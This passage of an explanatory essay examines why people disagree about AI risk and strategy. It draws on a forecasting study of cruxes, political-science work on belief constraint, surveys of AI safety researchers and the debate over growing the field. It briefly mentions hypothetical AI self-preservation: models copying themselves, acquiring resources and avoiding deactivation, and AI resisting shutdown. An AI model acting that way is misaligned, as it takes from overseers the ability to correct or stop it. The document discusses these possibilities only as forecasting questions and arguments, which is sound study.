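Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the best convergent crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude that the most advanced AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. Counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together, this question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The runner-up was the best for seven pairs.

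For example, in the pair in the middle of the ranking, Blake, a skeptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9% (both names are aliases). If METR found these abilities, Blake would rise to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so they would be further apart. If it didn't, Blake would fall to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%, so they would be closer. Their compromise probability that METR would find the abilities was about 22%, so on average they could expect to end up slightly closer.

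FRI describes this as closing 5.35% of the gap, or 1.22 percentage points out of 22.7, but the 5.35% is on the logarithmic scale. In ordinary percentage points, the same forecasts give an expected gap of about 21.7, which is 4.6% smaller. On either scale, the best question that 22 people found in eight weeks would leave about 95% of this pair's disagreement in place.

Most of the expected convergence comes from the case where METR finds nothing and people like Yael worry a little less. A positive finding would raise the median skeptic's estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but the skeptic thought such a finding was too unlikely to contribute much to the expected convergence.

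Each group's most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. For skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would halve their estimates of the risk. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen evidence that would change yours, so these questions could be informative even though participants probably weren't planning to copy anyone.

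The question about alignment researchers was also the most divergent crux, because the median skeptic's estimate would not change whatever the five said. For example, Riley put the risk at 30%, and Claire, a skeptic, put it at a billionth. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Riley thought the second outcome was four times as likely, and Claire's estimate would not change either way, so the two would probably end up further apart. One skeptic said that if these researchers don't convince him now, he isn't sure why a change in their views should.

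The most informative longer-horizon question for the concerned group was whether the world would have a year of "transformative" growth by 2070, with output more than 15% above any earlier year. For the median concerned participant it was worth 9% of a crystal ball, more than any of the questions that closed in 2030. The two groups' forecasts did not overlap, with the highest skeptic at 11.2% and the lowest concerned participant at 15%. But the question was a divergent crux, partly because participants disagreed about what such growth would imply. Ten said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some reasoned that an economy growing that fast must have AI under control, and others that it must have very powerful AI.

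Several questions that people often argue about turned out to be of little or no use as cruxes. Neither faster American economic growth in the 2020s nor a law requiring AI systems to be tested before release would have changed the median participant's forecast in either group. The skeptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics by 2030, twice the concerned group's figure, but this would raise the median skeptic's forecast of catastrophe only from 0.10% to 0.12%. Pointing to a new capability may not persuade a skeptic who already expected it.

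The participants forecast each question separately. Nobody asked them what they would think if five surprising events happened together, so the small figures for single questions don't show how much the whole set would explain. Adding the figures wouldn't show this either, because many of the events would tend to happen together.

### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a large fall in human well-being. The two groups' total probabilities for these outcomes were much closer together than their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100.

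| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. The concerned group put about 40% on something very bad happening, and the skeptics put about 30%. The skeptics spread their probability over ten centuries, while the concerned group put nearly all of theirs before 2100.

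They also agreed that powerful AI is likely by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about what would happen next. When asked what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. Skeptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might develop powerful AI without using it widely.

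The two groups' agreement over a thousand years is real, but they partly have different outcomes in mind. The concerned group put most of its probability on extinction. The skeptics gave extinction before 2100 almost no probability, and were more worried than the concerned group about people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a global surveillance state. Because the groups expect different harms on different timescales, they may still disagree about what to do now.

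Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining disagreement isn't about AI. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world changes slowly and that long chains of events rarely turn out as predicted. The concerned group started from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrives, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humanity would go extinct, while the concerned group thought it was that humanity would survive alongside something smarter.

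In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that the concerned group has to rely on long arguments because it needs a theory of why history will be broken with, while people who predict nothing unprecedented can point to history itself. Another reader accepted this but still thought that if an argument can't move people with excellent forecasting records anywhere near its conclusion, that is strong evidence that the argument isn't good enough. The 2023 study could not show which of them is right, though the next few years may help to.

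### Loose questions and unreliable answers

A crux's score depends on how well the question is worded, and some participants thought some questions were too loose. One question was whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to want things like resources and survival whatever their final goals are. Both groups thought instrumental convergence was important to the risk, but the question had no value for the median participant in either group. One participant, Wesley, complained that everything depended on who decided what counted as a demonstration, which made his forecast "essentially meaningless even for a flash forecast".

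The METR question had a similar problem. One skeptic, James, pointed out that a model could pass all three parts while only barely having the abilities. Someone who thinks AI is safe may imagine a "yes" as a harmless technicality, while someone who is worried may imagine a machine fighting off a government. If so, they are answering different questions, and part of their measured disagreement would vanish if they saw the same event.

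Spending longer on a question could also reverse the answer. One question asked participants to imagine two AI disasters, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour on almost the same question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting forecast, perhaps because participants had considered how the public would react. Individual answers after an hour ranged from 6% to 90%.

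FRI calculated P(U|not C) from the other three probabilities, using the formula at the start of this section, instead of asking for it directly. This can produce an impossible result. For example, if someone puts catastrophe at 10%, the crux at 50%, and catastrophe given the crux at 30%, the crux alone accounts for a 15% chance of catastrophe, so P(U|not C) would have to be negative. FRI dropped 13 forecasts, about 2% of the total, because they were incoherent.

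The same rule limits how much a skeptic can expect to learn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%. One participant, who had started at a hundred-millionth, noticed this for himself. He thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change his forecast, almost certainly upwards, so he concluded that his current forecast was too low and raised it.

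The ranking of cruxes is also uncertain because each group had only eleven people. FRI repeatedly drew eleven people at random from each group, allowing repeats, and recalculated the results. The concerned group's top few questions usually stayed near the top, but most of the skeptics' ranking was noise.

People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. The concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would not move them much, but several then lowered their forecasts because governments were paying attention. The crux test in conversation has the same problem, because it relies on people knowing how they would react to news they haven't heard. The Forecasting Research Institute's public repository, *adversarial-collab*, has the code and the participants' conditional forecasts for anyone who wants to try other calculations.

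### Growing better questions

In the adversarial collaboration, participants thought of cruxes and then measured them. The Forecasting Research Institute has also tested a more systematic way of finding cruxes, called conditional trees. It describes these as simplified Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show how the probability of one event depends on others. An interviewer asks an expert which event in the next few years would most change their forecast. That event becomes a fork in the tree, with one branch for each outcome, and the expert can then say what they would want to know next on each branch.

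Ana and Ben could use this to look for the other half of their disagreement. On the branch where most newcomers join frontier companies, the best next question may be whether they do safety work there. On the other branch, it may be whether there are enough people to train newcomers. A list of separate cruxes wouldn't show that the next question depends on where newcomers end up.

The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023. FRI interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about human extinction from AI by 2100, and drew 75 questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts. The questions due to resolve in 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions from two forecasting sites.

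The researchers put the probability of seeing such a large difference by chance at 2.5%. But the popular questions were a weak comparison, since nobody had written them to be informative about extinction. The measure also reflects what eight superforecasters found informative, and in FRI's other studies superforecasters and worried experts found different questions informative. Finally, a question nine times as informative as a nearly useless one can still leave most of a disagreement unresolved.

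### What has happened since

The journal *Risk Analysis* published the adversarial collaboration in 2025, but nearly all of its questions stay open until 2030. A question can resolve as "yes" at any time but as "no" only at the deadline, which matters for the METR question because most of the expected convergence comes from a "no". For that question to resolve as "yes", an evaluation project has to conclude that leading models have all three abilities, in real conditions or something very close to them, so a worrying incident wouldn't be enough. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put ten questions from the other study to forecasters on its site, in a series that runs until 2100.

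In the original tournament, the median expert expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both groups' forecasts were too late, and the superforecasters were further off. This is some reason to trust them less on how fast AI will improve, but a much weaker reason to trust them less on extinction, since many skeptics expected powerful AI this century anyway and doubted that it would kill everyone.

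The Forecasting Research Institute also runs panels of experts and skilled forecasters who make predictions about AI progress and other subjects (*About FRI*). Asking a panel the same questions more than once can show whether the views of worried experts and skeptical forecasters are moving closer together before the 2030 deadline, which a single eight-week study could not.

### From risk to strategy

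The 22 participants in the 2023 study spent eight weeks on their disagreement about how large the risk is. The disputes over growth, talent and superintelligence are about what to do, often between people who agree that the risk is large. Even a crux that fully resolved the participants' disagreement might settle none of these disputes. One skeptic thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". The level of risk was therefore not a crux for his views on policy.

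Ana and Ben's question is closer to a choice about whether to double the field, but answering it wouldn't settle that choice. Suppose Ana is right that doubling the field has an 80% chance of lowering the risk. If it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points when it works and raises it by 0.5 points when it backfires, then on average it raises the risk by 0.02 points (0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.1). Ana could be confident that doubling the field would probably help and still be right to oppose it. She would also need to know whether the same money would achieve more elsewhere. And if some options protect people alive today and others protect people in the distant future, she and Ben could agree on every forecast and still choose differently because they weigh the two groups differently.

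Conditional forecasts can also mislead someone choosing between strategies, because a crux can be associated with catastrophe without causing it. Most participants in the 2023 study seem to have treated each crux as evidence about the world. If the American government passes strict AI laws by 2030, something frightening may have prompted them, so a forecaster could sensibly say that catastrophe is more likely in worlds with such laws while believing that the laws make everyone safer. Similarly, the field might double because a disaster sends thousands of people looking for safety jobs. A funder deciding whether to pay for the doubling needs to know what its money would change, so it should ask Ana and Ben to forecast the risk if it funds the growth and the risk if it spends the same money on something else, with everything up to that decision the same.

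## Testing whether several disputes rest on the same belief

Farah, another invented character, wants the AI safety community to grow faster, is glad that so many of its researchers work at Anthropic, and would rather see companies build superintelligence carefully than see governments ban it. A friend who disagrees on all three wants to know whether these are separate opinions or all follow from one belief about AI companies. If they share a basis, evidence about that belief could change her mind on all three. Otherwise, the friend will have to argue each one separately.

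It is safer to ask Farah whether her views of Anthropic and superintelligence rest on the same belief than to guess, as people often do, from which opinions go together. The two views may rest on different beliefs even if most people who share her view of Anthropic also share her view of superintelligence.

### The grid

Farah's friend can put the crux test to her for each pair of belief and dispute. The friend records her answers in a grid, with disputes in the columns and beliefs that might matter in the rows. Four obvious candidates for the rows are how hard alignment is, how soon transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) will arrive, whether AI companies deserve trust, and whether a halt is feasible.

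| If Farah came to believe that... | Growth (now: faster) | Concentration (now: good) | Superintelligence (now: build it carefully) |
|---|---|---|---|
| alignment is much harder than she thinks | No change | No change | Halt |
| transformative AI is 30 years away, not five | No change | No change | No change |
| AI companies will drop any safety measure that costs them much | No change | Bad | Halt |
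| governments could enforce a halt | No change | No change | Halt |

Trust in AI companies is a crux for Farah in two of the disputes, so the friend was partly right. Her view on growth doesn't depend on it, and none of her conclusions depend on when transformative AI arrives.

The last column shows that Farah's view on superintelligence holds only if alignment is manageable, the companies will behave, and nobody could enforce a halt. The friend could dispute any of these claims, but only disputing the one about companies would also affect Farah's view of Anthropic.

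An empty column is harder to interpret. Farah's support for growth may depend on a belief that isn't in the grid, such as that there are plenty of good mentors. Or she may have two reasons that would each be enough alone, like Ben with the crocodiles and the poisoned water. The friend can check by asking whether she would still support growth if she gave up two beliefs at once.

The claim in a row has to mean the same thing in every column. Farah may take "AI companies" to mean Anthropic when she thinks about concentration and the whole industry when she thinks about superintelligence. If so, the two changes in the row come from different beliefs. It would be better to ask about a specific claim, such as that Anthropic would release a model its own safety staff considered too dangerous if a competitor was about to release a similar one.

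It is also possible that Farah would turn against concentration only because she had turned against building superintelligence and saw no point in helping a company build it. To find out, the friend can ask her to imagine distrusting the companies but still thinking, for some other reason, that careful building is the best option. If she would want researchers to leave Anthropic even then, her trust in companies affects that view directly.

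To study a group, a researcher would need a separate grid for each person, because totals don't show whether the same people would change their minds in both disputes. Suppose that, out of twenty people, distrust of the companies would change ten people's minds about concentration and ten people's minds about superintelligence. If these are the same ten people, half the group has a shared crux, but if they are two different sets of ten, nobody does. It also helps to record each person's new position, not just "changes", because two people can react to the same news in opposite ways. On learning that transformative AI is 30 years away, one person may see no hurry to recruit, while another may think there is finally time to train people properly.

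These cells record only whether someone would change sides. A conditional forecast in each cell would also show how much their confidence would change.

### Converse on constraint

Political scientists have worked on a similar problem for decades, because voters' opinions also come in sets. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, called the connection between a person's opinions "constraint" and distinguished two kinds. Static constraint is how well you can predict someone's other opinions from one of them. For instance, an American who opposes expanding Social Security probably also opposes nationalising industries. Dynamic constraint is the probability that changing one opinion would make someone feel they had to change another.

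The crux test is for dynamic constraint, meaning whether changing one belief would change the others. Most surveys measure only static constraint, meaning how well one opinion predicts another. Concluding from correlated opinions that they share a premise therefore means inferring dynamic constraint from static constraint.

Converse thought opinions could be linked for logical, psychological or social reasons. He illustrated the logical kind with a government budget. Nobody can consistently want higher spending, lower revenue and a smaller deficit, though people may not notice the conflict. For example, American adults who wanted more welfare services tended to insist more on cutting taxes.

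The three disputes in AI safety are almost logically independent. Someone can favour or oppose growth, favour or oppose concentration, and favour careful building or a halt, and all eight combinations are consistent. If some combinations are much more common than others, something other than logic must explain why.

Psychological constraint comes from arguments whose conclusions seem to follow but don't strictly have to. Converse describes the Shakers, a religious community that required plain dress, celibacy, shared property and withdrawal from the world. They loved machinery and invented an early washing machine, though a visitor who knew the Amish would expect them to dislike machines. A "crowning posture", Converse's term for a very general belief from which the holder derives many specific ones, often ties such a set of beliefs together. Social Darwinists, for example, derived theirs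 from the survival of the fittest. In AI safety, a plausible crowning posture is that well-informed insiders can steer a technology better than the public can. Someone who held it might want safety researchers inside the companies and distrust campaigns for a ban, and both views would rest on that shared premise.

Converse believed that social sources mattered most. People in the same position in society have similar interests and hear similar information, so they come to share opinions that have no other connection. Very few people put a wide-ranging set of ideas together themselves. Everyone else receives the ideas in "packages" and learns which ones go together, often without learning why. He expected a very large majority of Americans to know that communists were atheists, but would have been surprised if more than a quarter had tried to explain the link.

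The packages of positions can change while people argue for them just as confidently. Converse notes that the American temperance movement seemed a natural ally of small-town Republicans by his time, but some eighty years earlier it had important alliances with the urban left and defended them just as well.

Farah's friend could ask her why her opinions go together, but her answer would be weaker evidence than it seems. Converse points out that people also develop abstract reasons for combinations of opinions they first held because of their social position, and members of the AI safety community are unusually good at producing abstract reasons. Being articulate helps her less with the crux test, because she has to give something up.

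### A correlation without a shared premise

Suppose a researcher asks 100 people in AI safety whether they favour faster growth and whether they favour concentrating talent at one company. Fifty of them work at that company. Among these staff, 80% favour growth and 80% favour concentration, and the two opinions are independent. Among the other fifty, 20% favour each, again independently.

| | Favour both | Growth only | Concentration only | Neither |
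|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 32 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Outsiders | 2 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Everyone | 34 | 16 | 16 | 34 |

The two opinions are correlated across all 100 people, but the correlation within each group is zero. In the bottom row, 34 of the 50 people who favour growth also favour concentration, compared with 16 of the 50 who don't favour growth. The correlation is (0.34 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.36, which is large for a survey of opinions, so the two would look closely connected to a researcher who saw only that row. Among the staff, 32 of the 40 who favour growth also favour concentration, as do eight of the ten who don't, which is 80% in both cases. Once you know where someone works, their view on growth doesn't help you predict their view on concentration.

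Working at the company is associated with both opinions, but the table doesn't show why. Employees may have adopted their colleagues' views, or they may have already held those views and taken the job because of them. The researcher could distinguish these explanations by asking people before they start work and again a year later. However, a change of mind would not prove that they deferred to their colleagues, since employees also learn things about a company that outsiders can't.

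Alternatively, the staff may trust the company while the outsiders don't, and this trust may support both opinions. Trust would then be a shared premise that the researcher didn't measure. But the zero correlations limit this explanation. If only some of the staff trusted the company, they would tend to favour both growth and concentration, and the two opinions would correlate among the staff. So trust can explain the whole pattern only if nearly all the staff trust the company and nearly all the outsiders don't. In that case, trust and employment would divide people in almost the same way, and statistics couldn't reliably separate their effects. The researcher would have to ask employees what they would conclude about growth, and about concentration, if they stopped trusting their employer.

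Deference can also pass the crux test. If Farah favours both growth and concentration because colleagues she respects do, then "my colleagues are probably right" is a crux for her in both disputes. The grid should include a row for this, in which she imagines that the people whose judgement she trusts most have changed their minds. A friend who learns that Farah is deferring should probably talk to her colleagues instead of arguing with her about mentors.

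The opposite mistake is to see no correlation and conclude that there is no shared premise. Nearly everyone in the AI safety community believes that AI could cause a catastrophe. Many of them would lose interest in all three disputes if they stopped believing it, so it is a crux for them in each one. But a belief that everyone in a sample holds can't correlate with anything. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* raises a milder version of the problem. People who think very capable AI is far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety, so a survey of leaders will include few of them, and it will be hard to tell from the results what difference that belief makes.

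In the Niskanen Center's *How we connect our political beliefs*, the psychologist Mark Brandt discusses his research on how people's beliefs are connected. He finds that beliefs which go together across a population need not be the ones that individuals connect in their own minds, and that the individual's connections are the better guide to how their opinions will change. This is a good reason to fill in the grid one person at a time.

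### Changing one opinion and watching the others

A researcher can also test for dynamic constraint by changing one opinion and seeing whether others follow. *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (Coppock and Green, 2022) reports such a test on about 7,700 Americans in three samples. One sample was made up of congressional staff, journalists and other professionals, whom the study treated as political elites, and the other two came from the general public. Participants read either nothing or one of four newspaper articles, each criticising government interference in a different area: railways, income tax, health care for veterans, or banking. Then everyone answered questions about all four areas.

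The articles persuaded people about the subjects they covered, with 39 of 48 effects statistically significant. If readers had drawn the general lesson that government wastes money, their opinions on the other three subjects should have moved too. Only nine of the 144 effects on those subjects were significant, and none remained so after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. *Errata on Coppock and Green (2022)* puts the average effect on the other subjects at −1.7% of the effect on the article's own subject, correcting a published figure of 1.4%. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

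The elites are the most interesting group for studying AI safety. They had high static constraint, with an average correlation of 0.22 between their opinions in different areas, compared with 0.06 and zero in the two public samples. But they showed no detectable dynamic constraint, since changing one of their opinions affected the others no more than it did in the general public.

Coppock and Green suggest that elites are consistent because other people criticise them when they aren't. They tested part of this idea on people who had said they wanted both a smaller government and more spending on education. The researchers pointed out the inconsistency to half of them, who then asked for less spending in other areas. *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics (2023)* describes another experiment, in which reminding people of ideological norms before asking about policies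 made their answers more ideological.

The AI safety community is small and argumentative, and its members write long public comments about each other's inconsistencies. It could easily produce matching sets of opinions in the same way, but these experiments don't show that it does. An article about railways gives readers little reason to change their minds about bankers, and they may have had separate, good reasons for each view. Coppock and Green also admit that the people whose opinions they changed may have been those whose opinions were least connected beforehand.

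The findings also suggest caution in using the grid. In the experiments, opinions mostly stayed the same unless someone pointed out a connection, and filling in the grid draws attention to every connection it covers. When Farah says that she would turn against concentration, her answer shows what she would conclude if she thought about the link. She might read the same news and never think about it. This matters little to her friend, who will be there to remind her, but it matters more to someone trying to predict how the community will react to events.

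Just asking the questions may also make people's opinions more consistent. Converse describes an experiment in which McGuire scattered logically related statements through a long questionnaire without telling the students about the connection. When the students took the same questionnaire a week later, their answers were more consistent. Anyone using the grid on a large group should therefore vary the order of the questions, and could give some participants only one column to see whether their answers differ.

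### Interviews and surveys in AI safety

The AI safety community has often surveyed its members about what they think, but less often about how one opinion depends on another. Around 2019, the research group AI Impacts interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic that advanced AI would be safe: Paul Christiano, Ernest Davis, Adam Gleave, Robin Hanson and Rohin Shah. All five seemed to expect gradual progress. Christiano and Shah both said that how institutions dealt with AI safety problems could change their views. That is close to naming a crux, but it concerns the size of the risk, and the interviewers did not follow up with questions about strategy. Because all five were chosen for their optimism, the interviews also can't show whether the same belief separates optimists from pessimists.

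The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, by the think tank Rethink Priorities, came closer to the right design. In October and November 2022, the think tank wrote to 229 people who knew about AI governance, and 107 replied. Respondents described their "theory of victory", their main plan for how humanity could get through the arrival of transformative AI. They also said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 narrower goals, how high they thought the risk was, and when they expected transformative AI. Because the same people answered all these questions, an analyst can check whether those who expect transformative AI soon favour different goals, or whether a person's theory of victory predicts their answers better than their risk estimate does. These would still be correlations, open to the same doubts as the 0.36 above. Rethink Priorities shares a summary of the results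 on request, subject to a sharing policy.

Surveys of this kind are often too small to divide into subgroups. In 2023, the organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum asked 54 AI safety experts which kinds of talent the field lacked most and how it should relate to effective altruism. Both questions bear on the field's growth, but only 19 people answered. If ten of them worked at companies and nine elsewhere, one person changing their answer would noticeably move any correlation within either group. AE Studio, a technology company that also works on alignment, later surveyed alignment researchers, and the same caution applies to inferring shared premises from their answers to separate questions.

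Euan McLean's 17 interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, held between March 2023 and February 2024, are better for seeing how people reason. Ben Cottier wanted to slow AI development because he was not optimistic about finding good alignment strategies quickly. Alex Turner said he would prefer a slower natural pace, but opposed a pause because he thought it was a panicked response to baseless theories of how AI would go wrong. Both explained their positions on pausing by how serious they thought the alignment problem was, so their disagreement about its seriousness is a good candidate for a double crux. However, nobody applied the crux test to either of them or asked whether the same belief affected their views on growth or Anthropic.

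Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, is the best example in the interviews of someone with one theme running through several disputes. She complained of an "elite disruptor mindset", in which safety people expect to steer AI through back-room deals, and gave the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic as an example. She argued for educating the public instead, and suspected that the community had kept itself small on purpose to avoid people it considered stupid. Her opinions on companies, regulation and newcomers seem to come from a distrust of insiders, but they could also be three separate opinions that she describes in similar terms. It would have helped to ask one more question about each opinion, such as whether she would still favour public campaigning if she learned that the insiders' deals had mostly worked.

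These interviews are a poor basis for statistics. McLean did not raise every topic with everyone, so "nine respondents" means at least nine. He sought out people with different opinions and backgrounds, and no one from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised MIRI. Four respondents thought that many people in the movement don't think enough for themselves, and one of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected "lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". If he is right, asking people directly about deference will miss some of it.

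*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is a larger survey that used statistics to look for shared beliefs. It questioned 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those emailed. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and only about 9% worked on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements and said whether humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI) never, eventually but not soon, soon, or as fast as possible. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

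Field found that the answers formed two clusters. Experts in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI and that others overstate the catastrophic risks, and they wanted AGI sooner. Experts in the second saw future AI as an agent that would develop its own drives, and were more cautious. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AI off 3.4 on average, and those who never wanted it rated the statement 1.8.

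This is the static constraint that Converse described, and part of it probably comes from mixing different groups. The safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the statement about turning AI off and 1.57 on the one about people overstating the risks, while everyone else averaged about 2.9 and 3.3. Given these averages, the size of the group and the spread of the answers, this gap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.15 between the two statements, even if they were unrelated within each group. Field treated correlations of 0.25 and above as links between beliefs. So a group of about ten people, most of whom he had recruited through a single fellowship, could account for much of such a link, though not all of it.

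The experts who knew least about AI safety concepts were also the least worried, and Field suggests that their skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But the worry may have come first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field's experiment offered a way to check. He assigned each participant one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and then asked for their opinions again. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the effect was not statistically significant. Field takes this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust. It may equally mean that a few minutes' reading is a weak treatment and that the sample was too small to detect its effect, since only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

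The *Survey of AI safety leaders*, from February 2026, is more relevant to the three disputes because it also covered priorities for the field's resources. Fifty-nine attendees of a summit on existential security agreed to make their answers public. Like Rethink Priorities' survey, it can show whether people with different forecasts want to spend money differently. To find out whether the forecasts explain the difference, the organisers would have to ask the same people what they would fund if their forecasts were wrong.

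### Argument maps

An argument map shows how beliefs could support each other, with claims in boxes and arrows from each claim to those it bears on. If arrows from one claim lead towards two disputed conclusions, that claim may be a premise they share. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published an argument map for AI alignment in 2019. The Modelling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project built on their map and aimed to turn it into a model in which people could enter their own probabilities.

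*List of disagreements in AI safety* does something similar as an outline. Its main headings are large questions, such as when AGI will arrive and how likely it is to end in disaster, and under them are smaller questions that would help to answer them. Some smaller questions appear in several places, such as what the first AGI will look like, which comes up under timing, the probability of disaster, and the value of MIRI's mathematical research. Someone who changed their mind about it would have grounds to reconsider all three.

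The outline suggests collecting the innermost questions as the cruxes, because their answers would determine all the others. This differs from the sense of "crux" used here, since a particular person may never have considered an innermost question, or its answer might not change their mind. The outline also cites a warning from the researcher David Manheim that some of the disagreements may just be confusions about definitions, in which case one box on a map could stand for two different claims.

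An arrow on a map means that one belief ought to affect another, at least for someone who accepts the argument. It may not do so for Farah, and the map can't show whether she got both beliefs from her colleagues. Maps are most useful for choosing the rows of a grid, because they include beliefs that people might overlook when nobody in the room holds them, and they show which two rows might be the same belief at different levels of detail. The list of disagreements is less useful for choosing the columns, since its headings cover timing, danger and research methods, but not how fast the community should grow or where its members should work.

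### Cruxes about method

Some of the beliefs that might connect several disputes are about how to reason. *Some “meta-cruxes” for AI x-risk debates* proposes four, which its author describes as personal impressions from several years of reading:

- how much to trust a long theoretical argument without experimental evidence
- how much weight to give to broad historical patterns, compared with a detailed account of the case at hand
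- how far to defer to people who know more
- how much risk to tolerate

At least nine of McLean's 17 interviewees thought the AI safety movement had relied too heavily on theoretical arguments. This belief could affect more than one dispute. Someone who distrusts such arguments may find the case for a halt unconvincing, and may also want safety researchers at the AI companies, where they can run experiments on the newest models. But people with similar doubts can reach different conclusions. Adam Gleave didn't find long, abstract arguments compelling, though he wanted more safety researchers who were independent of corporate interests, for example in universities.

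Deference works differently from the other meta-cruxes. The meta-cruxes account predicts that people would converge if they all deferred more, since they would rely on many of the same experts, and spread out if they all deferred less. In a community of deferential people, opinions on growth, talent and superintelligence would therefore be strongly correlated even if the experts had reached each opinion for an unrelated reason.

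The crux test is hard to apply to beliefs about method. If Farah tries to imagine trusting theoretical arguments more, she has to guess how she would have judged dozens of arguments over many years, and her answer will be nearly worthless. Her friend could narrow the question by asking for one argument she rejects mainly because nobody has tested it, such as the argument that a capable AI system would resist being switched off whatever its goals were. The friend could then ask what she would conclude about growth, Anthropic and superintelligence if experiments had confirmed that argument.

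## The dispute over growing the community

The size of the AI safety field depends on who counts as a member. A narrow count would include only people who have done research on making AI systems safe, while a broad one would add policy staff, students with grants to learn the subject, and perhaps everyone at a company founded with the intention of being careful. Some signs of growth measure money or activity instead of people. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that Bergal's capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving gave away more than $150 million in 2025. A tally in the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) shows that new posts on LessWrong rose from 1,303 in 2016 to 4,538 in 2022, though the forum covers much besides AI.

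### The multiplier argument

Bergal starts by comparing spending a little time on safety work yourself with spending the same time getting an equally talented friend to do such work for the rest of their life. If you succeed, the world gets almost two careers of safety work instead of one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that persuading the friend takes a year and that they would then work for 30 years. Recruiting them beats a year of your own work if the chance of success is more than one in 30. But if you are ten times as productive as your friend, the chance has to be more than one in three. The argument therefore depends on how valuable your own work would have been and how easily you can persuade people as able as you.

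It also matters what the friend would have done otherwise. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient, told Bergal that having people around her at Oxford who thought about AI safety perhaps sped her up by six months. Her colleague Julian Hazell says a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster, but thinks he would probably have entered the field anyway. Spending a year to bring one friend in six months early isn't worthwhile, but a programme that does the same for fifty people gains 25 years of work, which could easily exceed the time its staff spend running it.

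One commenter under Bergal's post asked about people who are already doing good elsewhere, such as someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless. Recruiting them means losing whatever they would have achieved there. A supporter of recruitment replied that they knew two doctors with strong public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk, but two successes don't show how such moves turn out on average.

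Bergal admits that she has no rigorous way to compare capacity-building with direct work and relies on her own and her colleagues' intuitions. In 2021 she divided her time between technical safety and capacity-building grants. She later moved to capacity-building full time because she thought that team was several times more impactful, maybe ten times. She thinks the opportunities in technical grantmaking have improved a lot since then.

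People who agree with Bergal don't all draw the same conclusion about careers. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood, also thinks people do too little capacity-building, but he stresses that researchers should do more of it alongside their research. They would keep their jobs and do more mentoring and teaching, whereas Bergal wants many of them to change jobs.

### The 2023 survey

Bergal has more evidence that persuasion works. In 2023 her team asked 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Each listed up to four influences without prompting. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came first, named by 25% of respondents, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20% and effective altruism conferences at 12%. Eleven per cent named Yudkowsky's writing.

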